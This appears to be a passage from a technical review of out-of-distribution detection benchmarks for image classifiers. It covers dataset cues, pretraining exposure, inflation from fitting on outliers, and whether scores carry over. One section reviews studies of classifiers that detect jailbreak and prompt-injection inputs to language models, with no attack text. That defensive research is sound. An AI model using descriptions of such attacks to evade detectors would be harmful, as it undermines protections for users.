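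For example, zooming in on one ostrich photograph lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%, which was still higher than its confidence for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. ViM scored the ostrich as more familiar than over 99% of those pictures before the zoom, but only 61.6% afterwards.

One experiment used untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so no input should be more foreign to it than any other, and a detector should score an AUROC of about 0.5. ImageNet-OOD scored roughly 0.5, but blurred versions of ImageNet pictures scored higher and noisy versions lower, so the detectors were reacting to image properties unrelated to learned classes. The same test could be used to check a new outlier dataset, and it takes little compute. If an untrained network separates the dataset from the training data, some low-level cue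 must differ between them. A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence that no such cue exists, since a trained network may respond to subtler cues.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that Max-Logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD came from scoring misclassified ID images as more familiar. It ranked the outliers almost exactly as the softmax score did. This raises AUROC because the misclassified images still count as ID. The softmax score is better at catching wrong answers of any kind, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841.

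NINCO and ImageNet-OOD fix different problems, and each partly fills a gap in the other. NINCO's images contain no objects from the training classes, but they come from several websites and datasets, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky suspect that hidden differences of style remain. ImageNet-OOD controls style more tightly, but its outlier classes include no living things, whereas most of NINCO's are species, so ImageNet-OOD cannot test whether a detector notices a new species.

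### Classes seen in earlier training

A class that is absent from the ID data may still have been in the network's earlier training data. Many classifiers are pretrained on a large general dataset before a shorter round of training on the ID classes. Suppose the cat-dog classifier was first trained on all of ImageNet. Its features would already distinguish airplanes from animals, so a test with airplanes would be weak evidence of how the detector handles kinds of input that were absent from all of the network's training.

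This creates a problem for ImageNet-OOD. It uses images from ImageNet-21K to match the style of the training data, but modern networks are often pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, object that such networks may have seen similar pictures, which could inflate their scores. This objection applies to any network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and tested on ImageNet-OOD, but not to the results in the table above, because all 13 networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

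A detector does not seem to benefit reliably from its network having seen the test classes in pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K generally improved detection on NINCO. If familiarity with the test classes were the reason, the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K should have benefited most, but the study found no substantial difference. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, and a ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet the best detector, which used a ViT pretrained on the same collection, accepted 98% of them as ID.

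To avoid testing on outliers that a model has already seen, Krumpl and colleagues use pictures that are unlikely to be in any pretraining collection. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts and grains. A camera photographed the items as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. Every image has the same blue background, which also removes most of the visual differences that could reveal an image's source. The team photographed one class at a time and cleaned the machine between classes. In a later check of 63,936 images, inspectors found only 25 with an unexpected object.

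One of the dataset's tasks is to tell seven kinds of almond product apart. The outliers come in four groups. "Near" outliers are other foods, and "far" outliers are non-food items such as glass and stones. "Extreme" outliers are pictures from ImageNet and three other public datasets, and "synthetic" outliers are computer-made patterns and corrupted images. Krumpl and colleagues trained the same small network, ConvNeXt-P, once from random weights and once after pretraining on ImageNet. This table shows how pretraining changed the AUROC of three detectors. The third, GRAM, uses correlations between activations in several layers of the network.

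| Outliers | Softmax probability | ViM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.731 → 0.877 | 0.622 → 0.932 | 0.914 → 0.936 |
| Far | 0.746 → 0.894 | 0.618 → 0.942 | 0.948 → 0.941 |
| Extreme | 0.575 → 0.939 | 0.978 → 0.997 | 1.000 → 0.999 |
| Synthetic | 0.611 → 0.939 | 0.881 → 0.985 | 1.000 → 0.996 |

Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of the gain on extreme outliers to exposure during pretraining, because that group includes ImageNet pictures. The network had not seen these pictures, which came from ImageNet's test set, but it had learned their classes. With the softmax score, the extreme outliers show the largest gain (0.364), but the synthetic images gained almost as much (0.328), and the network was not exposed to those in pretraining on ImageNet photographs. With ViM, the gains were much larger on the near and far outliers, which also came from the sorting machine, than on the extreme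 ones. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from better features in general. Exposure may also help with the ImageNet pictures, but this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

Pretraining did not help every detector either. With GRAM, FPR95 on the far outliers got worse, rising from 22.4% to 40.2%.

Exposure is a bigger concern for models trained on images and text collected from across the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. To use it as a classifier, users write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and pick the text that best matches the image. A simple detector flags an image if no class text stands out as a good match. Even if the detector was trained on few or no labelled ID images, CLIP may have learned from millions of pictures of the supposed outliers.

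Li, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways CLIP's existing knowledge of an outlier class could affect a test. CLIP might use that knowledge to assign the image to one of the ID classes, which lowers the score. Some detectors also give CLIP texts describing what is not in the ID set, sometimes with the word "no" or "not". With these detectors, CLIP may recognise the outlier by name, which raises the score without showing that the detector can handle something new. The researchers suggest testing on specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite pictures.

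ICONIC-444 is specialised in this way, and CLIP did badly on it. On the almond task, two detectors that used CLIP without further training had average AUROCs of 0.277 and 0.279. Both are below 0.5, which means the outliers usually matched the almond descriptions better than the almonds did. On synthetic images, one of the detectors fell to 0.096. A third detector, which trained on 16 ID images, reached an average of 0.756.

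CLIP's good results on ordinary photographs do not carry over to this domain, but the difference does not show how much of those results came from exposure. CLIP could not do the underlying classification task either. Its accuracy on the seven almond classes was 20.3% with standard texts and 34.7% after Krumpl and colleagues improved them, while an ordinary network trained on the task had 95.5%. A detector that compares images with class descriptions cannot work if the model fails to match the ID images to their own descriptions.

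A more direct approach is to ask which concepts a given model can recognise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, start from the point that a concept's absence from the ID label list does not make it unknown to a pretrained model. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, pairs each image $x$ with a concept $a$, such as a particular fictional object. It counts the concept as recognised by model $m$ if

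$$s_m(x,a) > \tau_m,$$

where $s_m$ is the similarity that the model computes between the image and the text "a photo of" that concept. The threshold $\tau_m$ differs between models because their similarities have different scales. To set it, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 images from four ordinary datasets and found each image's best match among all the concept texts. They then put the threshold just high enough for about 95% of those best matches to fall below it.

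The main set has 30,752 images, which Luo and colleagues filtered to exclude anything too close to ImageNet's classes or to a list of rarer ones. Even so, the best of 37 models recognised the assigned concept in 79.8% of the images, and the worst in 1.3%. A fixed outlier dataset is therefore not equally new to every model. Recognition did not rise steadily with newer models, averaging 73.6% for those released in 2022, 62.9% for 2023 and 72.5% for 2025.

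Every model did worse on a harder subset of 14,285 images, partly because Luo and colleagues selected images that one version of CLIP rated as having low similarity to their assigned concept. The benchmark tests recognition, not OOD detectors, so it does not measure how much a detector gains when a model recognises an outlier. Its results show that a benchmark's "unseen" classes need to be checked against each model.

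Familiarity with the test outliers inflates a model's score only if the outliers in deployment are less familiar. If a company deploys CLIP and its users upload ordinary photographs, CLIP's broad pretraining will help in use just as it did in the test. Where inflation is a risk, an evaluator can train the network from scratch or choose outliers that are absent from the pretraining data. But training from scratch may make the features worse, as the ICONIC-444 comparison suggests, so the score may underestimate what the pretrained network can do.

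### Errors in class-split tests

A class-split test removes most cues to an image's source, but the evaluator can introduce a new error by dividing the classes incorrectly. If a class labelled as an outlier is also in the training data, the classifier learns to recognise the images that the detector is supposed to reject.

This error lowers the score because the detector accepts those images, which resemble its training data, and each one counts as a miss. The AUROC for such a class should be around 0.5, and it can be lower if that class is easier to classify than the others and the classifier is unusually confident about it. An evaluator who overlooked the error could then conclude that the detector was worse than guessing.

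Cross-dataset tests avoid this kind of leak because the evaluator has no list of classes to divide. But their outlier datasets can still contain examples of training classes, as Places and Species do.

A detector can also score very low when the division into normal images and outliers is correct. In Ahmed and Courville's tests with one held-out CIFAR-10 class, the softmax score's average precision was 49.1% for deer but only 14.1% for automobiles, against 10% for random guessing. This is probably because the remaining classes include trucks, so the classifier can confidently call an automobile a truck. In a harder test with ten types of car, ODIN's average precision for held-out ambulances was 9.5%, slightly below the 10% for random guessing. If the classifier is more confident about a new class than about the classes it trained on, the detector rates outliers as more normal than the normal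 images. CLIP's results on the almond task were inverted in the same way, and none of the outliers there belonged to a trained class.

An evaluator therefore needs to check both the class lists and the direction of the scores. Comparing the list of trained classes with the list of outlier classes will catch a leak, but it cannot reveal an inversion, because nothing is wrong with the lists. Looking for AUROCs below 0.5 will catch an inversion, but it can easily miss a leak. Suppose a classifier should train on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four as equally common outliers, and one of those four slips into the training data. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on the three new classes and 0.5 on the leaked one, the overall figure is

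$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5}{4} = 0.8,$$

which would not look suspicious. Results for each class separately would show that one of them is at chance, and the class lists would then show whether a leak or a difficult class is responsible.

The two faults also need different responses. The evaluator has to remove a leaked class from either the training data or the outlier set, and retrain the classifier if the training data changes. A real inversion is a finding about the detector and should stay in the results. Reversing the scores would raise an AUROC of 0.3 to 0.7, but if a leak had caused the low score, this would hide it. If the inversion is real, choosing to reverse the scores requires knowing which test images are outliers, and that information is not available in deployment.

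Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn instead of relying on a single split. This makes the result depend less on any unusually easy or hard class, and less on cues that remain even within one dataset. In ImageNet, for example, race cars usually appear on race tracks, and small ringneck snakes often appear in someone's hand. A detector could flag a held-out race car because of the track, which would raise the score for that class.

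## How much of the gain from fitting on outliers survives a new source

A detector fitted or tuned on samples from an outlier dataset can learn cues specific to that dataset, such as a shared background. Researchers usually guard against this by testing on held-out images from the same dataset. This test reveals whether the detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset.

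Suppose an engineer fits two detectors for the cat-dog classifier on half of SVHN's house numbers. One learns to flag anything unlike a cat or a dog, and the other learns to flag digits. On the other half of SVHN, both flag every image and get a perfect score. Testing on more house numbers would not tell the detectors apart, because they all contain digits. The engineer needs outliers from another source, such as photographs of foxes, which the digit detector would accept.

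### A test with a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, built a test around this idea. Most evaluations at the time used one ID dataset and one outlier dataset. Their procedure, OD-test, adds a second outlier dataset:

1. Train the method on the ID data, which leaves some of its settings open. For the softmax score, the only open setting is the threshold.
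2. Choose the settings that best separate ID images from one outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID images and a different outlier dataset. The two groups count equally, so random guessing gives 50%.
4. Repeat with other datasets in each role, and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test on all 46 possible pairs.

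One method was an ordinary network trained to separate the ID images from the first outlier dataset. It classified new images from those two datasets almost perfectly, but its accuracy averaged only 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. In general, the usual test most overrated the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN, which has few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy was below 80%.

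Some of these losses may come from the threshold. If the first outlier dataset is easy, the chosen threshold can be too high for harder outliers, even if the detector still ranks them above the ID images. OD-test also fits each method on only one outlier dataset, whereas a practitioner could combine several. Shafaei and colleagues advise using as varied a set as possible.

### Measuring the inflation

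Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, avoided both complications by measuring AUROC, which needs no threshold, and fitting on several outlier datasets at once. They paired 11 public ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's five ImageNet test datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures with OpenOOD's six for CIFAR-100. They split the ID evaluation images and each outlier dataset in half, using one half for fitting and the other for testing.

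Take SVHN as the test dataset for a CIFAR-100 network. Lee and Kang fitted each detector in two ways:

- **Within protocol.** The detector is fitted on ID images and the fitting half of SVHN.
- **Hold-out protocol.** The detector is fitted on the same ID images and the fitting halves of the other five outlier datasets.

They then tested both versions on the same images, which were new ID images and the other half of SVHN. If $w(t)$ is the AUROC on outlier dataset $t$ under the within protocol and $h(t)$ is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, the inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

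$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big).$$

To find out how much of a gain survives, Lee and Kang also needed a baseline that nobody had fitted or tuned on outliers. They built one from an observation by Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*. An ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An outlier tends to be fairly far from every class, so its distances vary less. Lee and Kang's score, VarRatio, combines this variance with the distance to the nearest class:

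$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big).$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from image $x$ to class $c$, computed after the feature vector is scaled to length 1. For example, suppose an ID image has squared distances of 1, 10 and 10 to three classes, and an outlier has 7, 10 and 10. The variances are 18 and 2, so the ID image scores about −2.9 and the outlier about 1.3.

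VarRatio has no constant to tune. Multiplying all the distances by a fixed number shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. It is also a demanding baseline. Lee and Kang compared it with ten other detectors that need no outliers, and it had the highest average AUROC on both benchmarks, even though they had given four of the others constants chosen on the test data. The form of the formula is still a choice, since the variance could have had more or less weight. But when they varied that weight and a second constant to get the best ImageNet test results, the AUROC rose by only about half a point on average. (A point here is 0.01 of AUROC.)

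The table shows the AUROC under the within protocol, then under the hold-out protocol, with the inflation in points in brackets. The "13 measures" are summaries such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits.

| What was fitted | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 → 0.891 (0) | 0.808 → 0.808 (0) |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset's fitting half | 0.899 → 0.894 (0.5) | 0.823 → 0.808 (1.5) |
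| Linear fit on 13 measures | 0.921 → 0.902 (1.9) | 0.852 → 0.804 (4.8) |
| Small neural network on 13 measures | 0.934 → 0.898 (3.5) | 0.876 → 0.798 (7.9) |
| Linear fit on all features | 0.989 → 0.917 (7.3) | 0.945 → 0.747 (19.8) |
| Small neural network on all features | 0.991 → 0.914 (7.7) | 0.942 → 0.745 (19.7) |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features seems to beat VarRatio, which used no outliers, by 13.7 points, but on a new source it is 6.1 points worse. On ImageNet, the same kind of fit has an apparent gain of 9.8 points, of which 2.5 points, or about a quarter, remain on a new source.

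The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR95 is 5.0% under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. Someone who relied on the 5.0% figure would expect the detector to miss one outlier in 20, but it would miss about one in three under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit's FPR95 rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

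No single dataset accounts for the inflation. With the linear fit on ImageNet features, it ranges from 2.8 points on OpenImage-O to 15.1 on SSB-hard. The datasets differ greatly in size, and SSB-hard supplies over half of the ImageNet outliers. For some of their fits, Lee and Kang repeated the comparison with each fitting dataset weighted equally and still found substantial inflation.

These results depend on how many outlier datasets the detector can learn from. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the detector's AUROC on a new source was 0.670 when it was fitted on one outlier dataset and 0.761 when it was fitted on five. The score was still rising at five, the most the benchmark allowed, so a larger collection might preserve more of the gain. This is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that outlier exposure needs varied training outliers.

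To control overfitting, Lee and Kang penalized large weights in their linear fits. They chose the strength of the penalty using samples from the same outlier datasets they were fitting on. Choosing it by holding out a whole dataset might produce a fit that transfers better.

### What the detector can learn from

Having too many adjustable parameters, the usual cause of overfitting, explains little of the inflation here, and the type of information used in the fit mattered more. Lee and Kang fitted models with 13 to about 540,000 parameters to the same 13 measures on ImageNet. As the models grew, the inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on new sources hardly changed (0.902 to 0.898).

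Suppose a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and horses, and a fox has distances of 8, 4 and 9 to those classes. A detector fitted on foxes can learn that being moderately close to "dog" indicates an outlier. That rule doesn't help with a zebra, whose distances might be 9, 8 and 4. But if the detector receives the distances in increasing order, both animals have distances of 4, 8 and 9, and what it learned from foxes applies equally to zebras.

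Lee and Kang ran this comparison on real networks. They fitted the same kind of linear model to either the sorted or the unsorted distances to all the classes, plus one other number that was the same in both versions. Sorting keeps the values and removes only the information about which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.8 and 16.8. The inflation was higher with unsorted distances on all 17 networks.

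This is good evidence that class information helps a fit recognise a particular outlier dataset. It can still be useful on a new source. Under the hold-out protocol, the unsorted version had a slightly higher AUROC on ImageNet (0.901 against 0.889) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (0.761 against 0.800). The hold-out score is therefore a better guide to choosing a detector than the inflation, since a detector with more inflation can still be the better one.

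Lee and Kang also compared the 13 summary measures, none of which reveals which class an image is near, with 13 random combinations of the network's features, which can reveal it. On ImageNet, the inflation was 1.9 points with the measures and 10.9 with the random combinations. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.8 and 20.4 points. They also found pairs of about equally good detectors in which the one with access to class identity had much more inflation. This suggests that the larger inflation with the random combinations isn't simply because they made poor detectors, with a hold-out AUROC of only 0.584 on ImageNet.

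### A formula for the inflation

For a linear fit, we can calculate the inflation from the positions of the outlier datasets in feature space. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image in outlier dataset $t$. We assume that the ID images and the outliers are spread around their averages in the same way, so we can rescale the features, as with the Mahalanobis distance, to make this spread 1 in every direction.

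A linear detector picks a direction $u$ of length 1 and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction. The separation between the outliers and the ID data, measured in standard deviations, is

$$d' = u \cdot \Delta_t.$$

Under the within protocol, the detector is fitted on dataset $t$, so the best direction points straight along $\Delta_t$. The separation is then the full length of the arrow, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. Under the hold-out protocol, the fit has only the other outlier datasets, so it points along their average arrow, $\bar{\Delta}$. If the angle between the two arrows is $\theta_t$, the separation is

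$$\frac{\bar{\Delta}\cdot\Delta_t}{\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t.$$

Subtracting this from the full length gives the inflation in units of separation:

$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

Suppose the arrow has length 3. If the other outliers lie in a rather different direction, so that the cosine is 0.4, the inflation is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. If the cosine is 0.9, the inflation is $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. With bell-shaped scores, a separation of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.983. On a new source, the AUROC would fall to 0.802 in the first case and to 0.972 in the second.

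These cosines are close to the averages Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet, 0.42 for inputs that reveal the class and 0.91 for inputs that hide it. The formula also explains why the 13 measures had less inflation than the 13 random feature combinations, even though they separated the outliers better. The measures had an average length of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, which gives a predicted inflation of about 0.18, and the actual inflation was 0.17. The random combinations had a length of only 0.55 but a cosine of 0.403, which gives about 0.33, and the actual inflation was 0.41.

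Across 274 combinations of network and input type, predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.973. The predictions were less accurate for individual values, with measured inflation ranging from about three quarters to five thirds of the prediction. The formula is exact only for linear detectors.

Lee and Kang point out that the formula needs only the fitting data, so a practitioner can estimate the inflation without refitting the detector for each held-out dataset. But the calculation requires at least two outlier datasets, because $\bar{\Delta}$ comes from the other datasets. It also cannot give the angle to a kind of outlier that nobody has collected.

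### When tuning one constant is safe

The smallest fit in Lee and Kang's experiments had no inflation when they tuned it in the way most researchers do. This was Kim and Yoon's MahaVar score:

$$S(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. Lee and Kang chose it from 26 values on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for tuning, and compared the results with those from a value chosen on the other test datasets. Average AUROC differed by at most 0.02 points, at about 0.894 on ImageNet and 0.807 on CIFAR-100, and FPR95 was not inflated either. The inflation of 0.5 and 1.5 points in the table appeared only when they tuned $\alpha$ separately on samples from each test dataset.

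This suggests that tuning on some outliers does not automatically make a score misleading, which is good news for the many published detectors that have a single constant tuned on OpenOOD's data. On ImageNet, the tuned score was also about two points better than the plain distance to the nearest class, but hardly better than VarRatio, which has nothing to tune.

Lee and Kang acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. OpenOOD's tuning and test sources overlap, which gives the tuned detector an advantage on one of five ImageNet tests and one of six CIFAR-100 tests. The other tests already use new sources, so an average over all the tests would show little inflation even if $\alpha$ fitted the designated dataset quite closely. The result does show that OpenOOD's designated data led to a value of $\alpha$ that worked about as well on average as one chosen on other sources.

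In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and measured FPR95 on each test dataset. Some detectors' results varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors changed. A researcher could therefore make one method look better than another just by choosing a different tuning set.

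The two findings are compatible because Lee and Kang measured whether one tuning choice gives an unfair advantage on average, while Mondal and colleagues measured how much the results vary between tuning choices. Suppose a detector's FPR95 on some test dataset is 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on which of three datasets the user tunes it on. If the designated dataset gives 40%, and so does tuning on a mixture of other sources, the inflation is zero. But a rival detector with an FPR95 of 45% would rank below this one when the tuning choice gives 30% or 40%, and above it when the choice gives 50%.

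The detectors also differed. Lee and Kang tested tuning one constant in one score. Mondal and colleagues studied five detectors, of which three have one parameter, one has three and one has seven. A detector with more parameters can adapt to its tuning data in more ways, which could explain part of the variation.

Even when a detector has only one parameter, its results can still depend on which outliers are used for tuning. Mondal and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. The AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.638 when they tuned on random noise and 0.864 when they tuned on photographs with small changes designed to confuse the classifier. For MobileNet-V2, the same two tuning methods gave almost identical results on every test dataset.

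Noise is an extreme choice of tuning data, and OpenOOD's designated photographs are much closer to its test images. The nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-50 averaged an AUROC of 0.902 on far-OOD data when tuned on those photographs, compared with 0.789 when tuned on noise. The two findings can therefore both hold, since tuning one constant can be harmless with suitable photographs but is not necessarily safe for every constant or with all tuning data. Mondal and colleagues respond by tuning on held-back training classes instead of outside data.

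A published constant, even one tuned fairly, may also work poorly on a different network. Lee and Kang compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe, and the best value of $\alpha$ on OpenImage-O was 0.076 for one and 0.007 for the other. They could largely correct for this by adjusting $\alpha$ to the typical size of each network's distances.

### The same gap in malicious-prompt detection

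Classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models show a similar gap. Malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 public datasets.

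In ordinary cross-validation, the classifier trains on part of every dataset and is tested on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.996, and the datasets' official test sets gave 0.997. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training only on the others, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One possible reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these is enough to label its prompts correctly. But the gap also appears on a dataset that is half malicious and half harmless, where accuracy on new samples was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on that dataset and 69.1% when it had not.

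Fomin does not claim that dataset-specific cues cause the gap. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made detection on held-out datasets slightly worse, which suggests that some of those directions also help identify attacks.

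The comparison with image detectors is only approximate. A malicious-prompt classifier learns to recognise attacks, whereas an OOD detector should flag anything unfamiliar. Holding out a dataset can also remove a whole type of attack from the training data, which by itself makes the task harder. Fomin also combined scores from classifiers trained on different data before calculating the AUROC. If some classifiers tend to give higher scores than others, combining them could lower the AUROC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well.

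However, *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports large drops on a simpler measure, accuracy. Malicious-prompt classifiers were over 98% accurate on new samples from familiar datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

Small changes to the input can recover some of the loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's prompt with a short instruction asking the language model to classify that prompt, then read the model's activations at that point. This raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about four points. The improvement was almost as large when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign".

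## Whether scores on chosen outliers predict performance on others

Suppose a researcher tests a detector that nobody tuned on outliers, using five outlier datasets with no mislabelled images, and publishes the average AUROC. A reader might conclude that the detector will score about as well on other outliers, that it will still beat the detectors it beat on these five, or that it will be useful in a deployed system. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

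### Whether the score carries over

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran ten post-hoc detectors on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests. ASH and SCALE adjust the network's features before computing the energy score.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | Average |
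|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.721 | 0.802 | 0.848 | 0.825 | 0.883 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.724 | 0.795 | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.841 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.638 | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.960 | 0.838 | 0.819 |
| ASH | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| SCALE | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.903 |

SCALE averaged about 0.936 on the other four datasets but scored only 0.772 on SSB-hard. Mislabelled images may explain part of that drop, though SCALE also scored only 0.852 on NINCO, which was checked by hand. The five datasets are not a random sample of all possible outlier datasets, but even if they were, the usual 95% prediction interval for the score on a sixth would run from about 0.63 to the maximum of 1, so the average would be a poor predictor of that score.

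AUROC varies more with the choice of outlier dataset than with the choice of detector. Averaged over the ten detectors, it ranges from 0.711 on SSB-hard to 0.913 on iNaturalist, while the detectors' averages over the five datasets range from 0.816 to 0.903.

Whether detectors can identify the same outliers can depend on the classifier's training labels. Long and colleagues trained one network to tell apart 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds. They trained another with all 100 breeds merged into a single "dog" class, alongside 99 other kinds of object. They then tested 15 detectors on separating the 100 breeds from 26 unseen ones. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.589 and 0.765 with the network trained on separate breeds, but between 0.500 and 0.530 with the network trained on the merged class. The second result is arguably what the classifier's owner would want, since an unseen breed is still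 a dog.

They explain this with a simple model. Take a linear classifier whose classes are bell-shaped clouds with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ and equal spread. The directions in which the centres differ make up what they call the semantic difference space:

$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}.$$

After training, the classifier's outputs depend only on where an input lies within $\mathcal{S}$. For example, if cats and dogs differ in ear shape but not in background colour, background colour has no effect on the outputs. An outlier that differs from dogs only in background colour gets the same outputs as a dog, and a detector that relies on those outputs can do no better than chance. In a simulation with four input dimensions, three detectors scored between 0.495 and 0.516 on outliers that differed only outside $\mathcal{S}$, and between 0.732 and 0.795 on outliers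 that also differed within it.

Real networks discard less information than this model predicts. Corrupting a photograph does not change its class, but the best detector still distinguished corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.862.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measured how far scores can fall. They took the classes of ImageNet-21K and removed those that overlap with ImageNet's own. For each of 525 public classifiers, they then rated the difficulty of every remaining class $y$ by the classifier's average confidence on 150 of its images:

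$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in y} \kappa(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is the confidence score, usually the maximum softmax probability. The higher the classifier's confidence in images of a foreign class, the harder that class is to detect. They sorted the classes by difficulty, formed overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, and picked 11 groups at even steps from the easiest to the hardest. The test used 50 other images from each class.

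Every classifier did worse as the difficulty rose, and AUROC was close to chance in the hardest group. Some decline is inevitable because the groups are sorted by confidence, but this decline is large enough that a respectable average can hide a thousand classes that the detector can barely distinguish from in-distribution data.

Which classes are hard depends on the classifier. Most classes fell into every one of the 11 levels for at least one model. A few did not, including the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

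A dataset that is hard for one model can be much easier for others. ImageNet-O, an outlier dataset meant to be difficult, consists of images that a ResNet-50 failed to detect with the softmax score. When Galil and colleagues tested all their models on it, that ResNet-50 did worse than every other model, and many did quite well. The ResNet-50's low score mostly reflects how the images were chosen.

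### Whether the ranking carries over

Detectors can keep the same ranking across outlier datasets even when their scores change. In the results of Long and colleagues, SCALE came first and ASH second among the ten detectors on all five datasets, so the results on any four datasets would have predicted the winner on the fifth. The nearest-neighbour score's rank was much less stable. It came third on Textures and last on both SSB-hard and iNaturalist. On the four datasets other than SSB-hard, it beat the softmax score by about 2.5 points on average, but on SSB-hard it was 8.3 points worse.

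ASH and SCALE also lose their lead on some outlier datasets. A version of ASH performed slightly worse than the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built to minimise differences in style. When Long and colleagues used drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's own classes as outliers, the nearest-neighbour score came first and SCALE sixth.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built two small artificial datasets to show why no kind of score is best on every dataset. Both have two training classes that a straight line can separate. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the training data and far from the line. A linear classifier assigns them very high confidence, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the line, where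 confidence is low, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 1. The distance score's AUROC falls to 0.325 because a few stray training points sit next to the outliers, while most of the training data are widely spread.

Tajwar and colleagues then compared the softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 ID-OOD pairs without tuning on outliers. ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat the softmax score on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. They stress that no detector won on all 16, which is a demanding standard, since winning on 14 is still a fairly consistent advantage. When they used only 10% of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on just three pairs, probably because its covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this study covered only three small training datasets and three established detectors.

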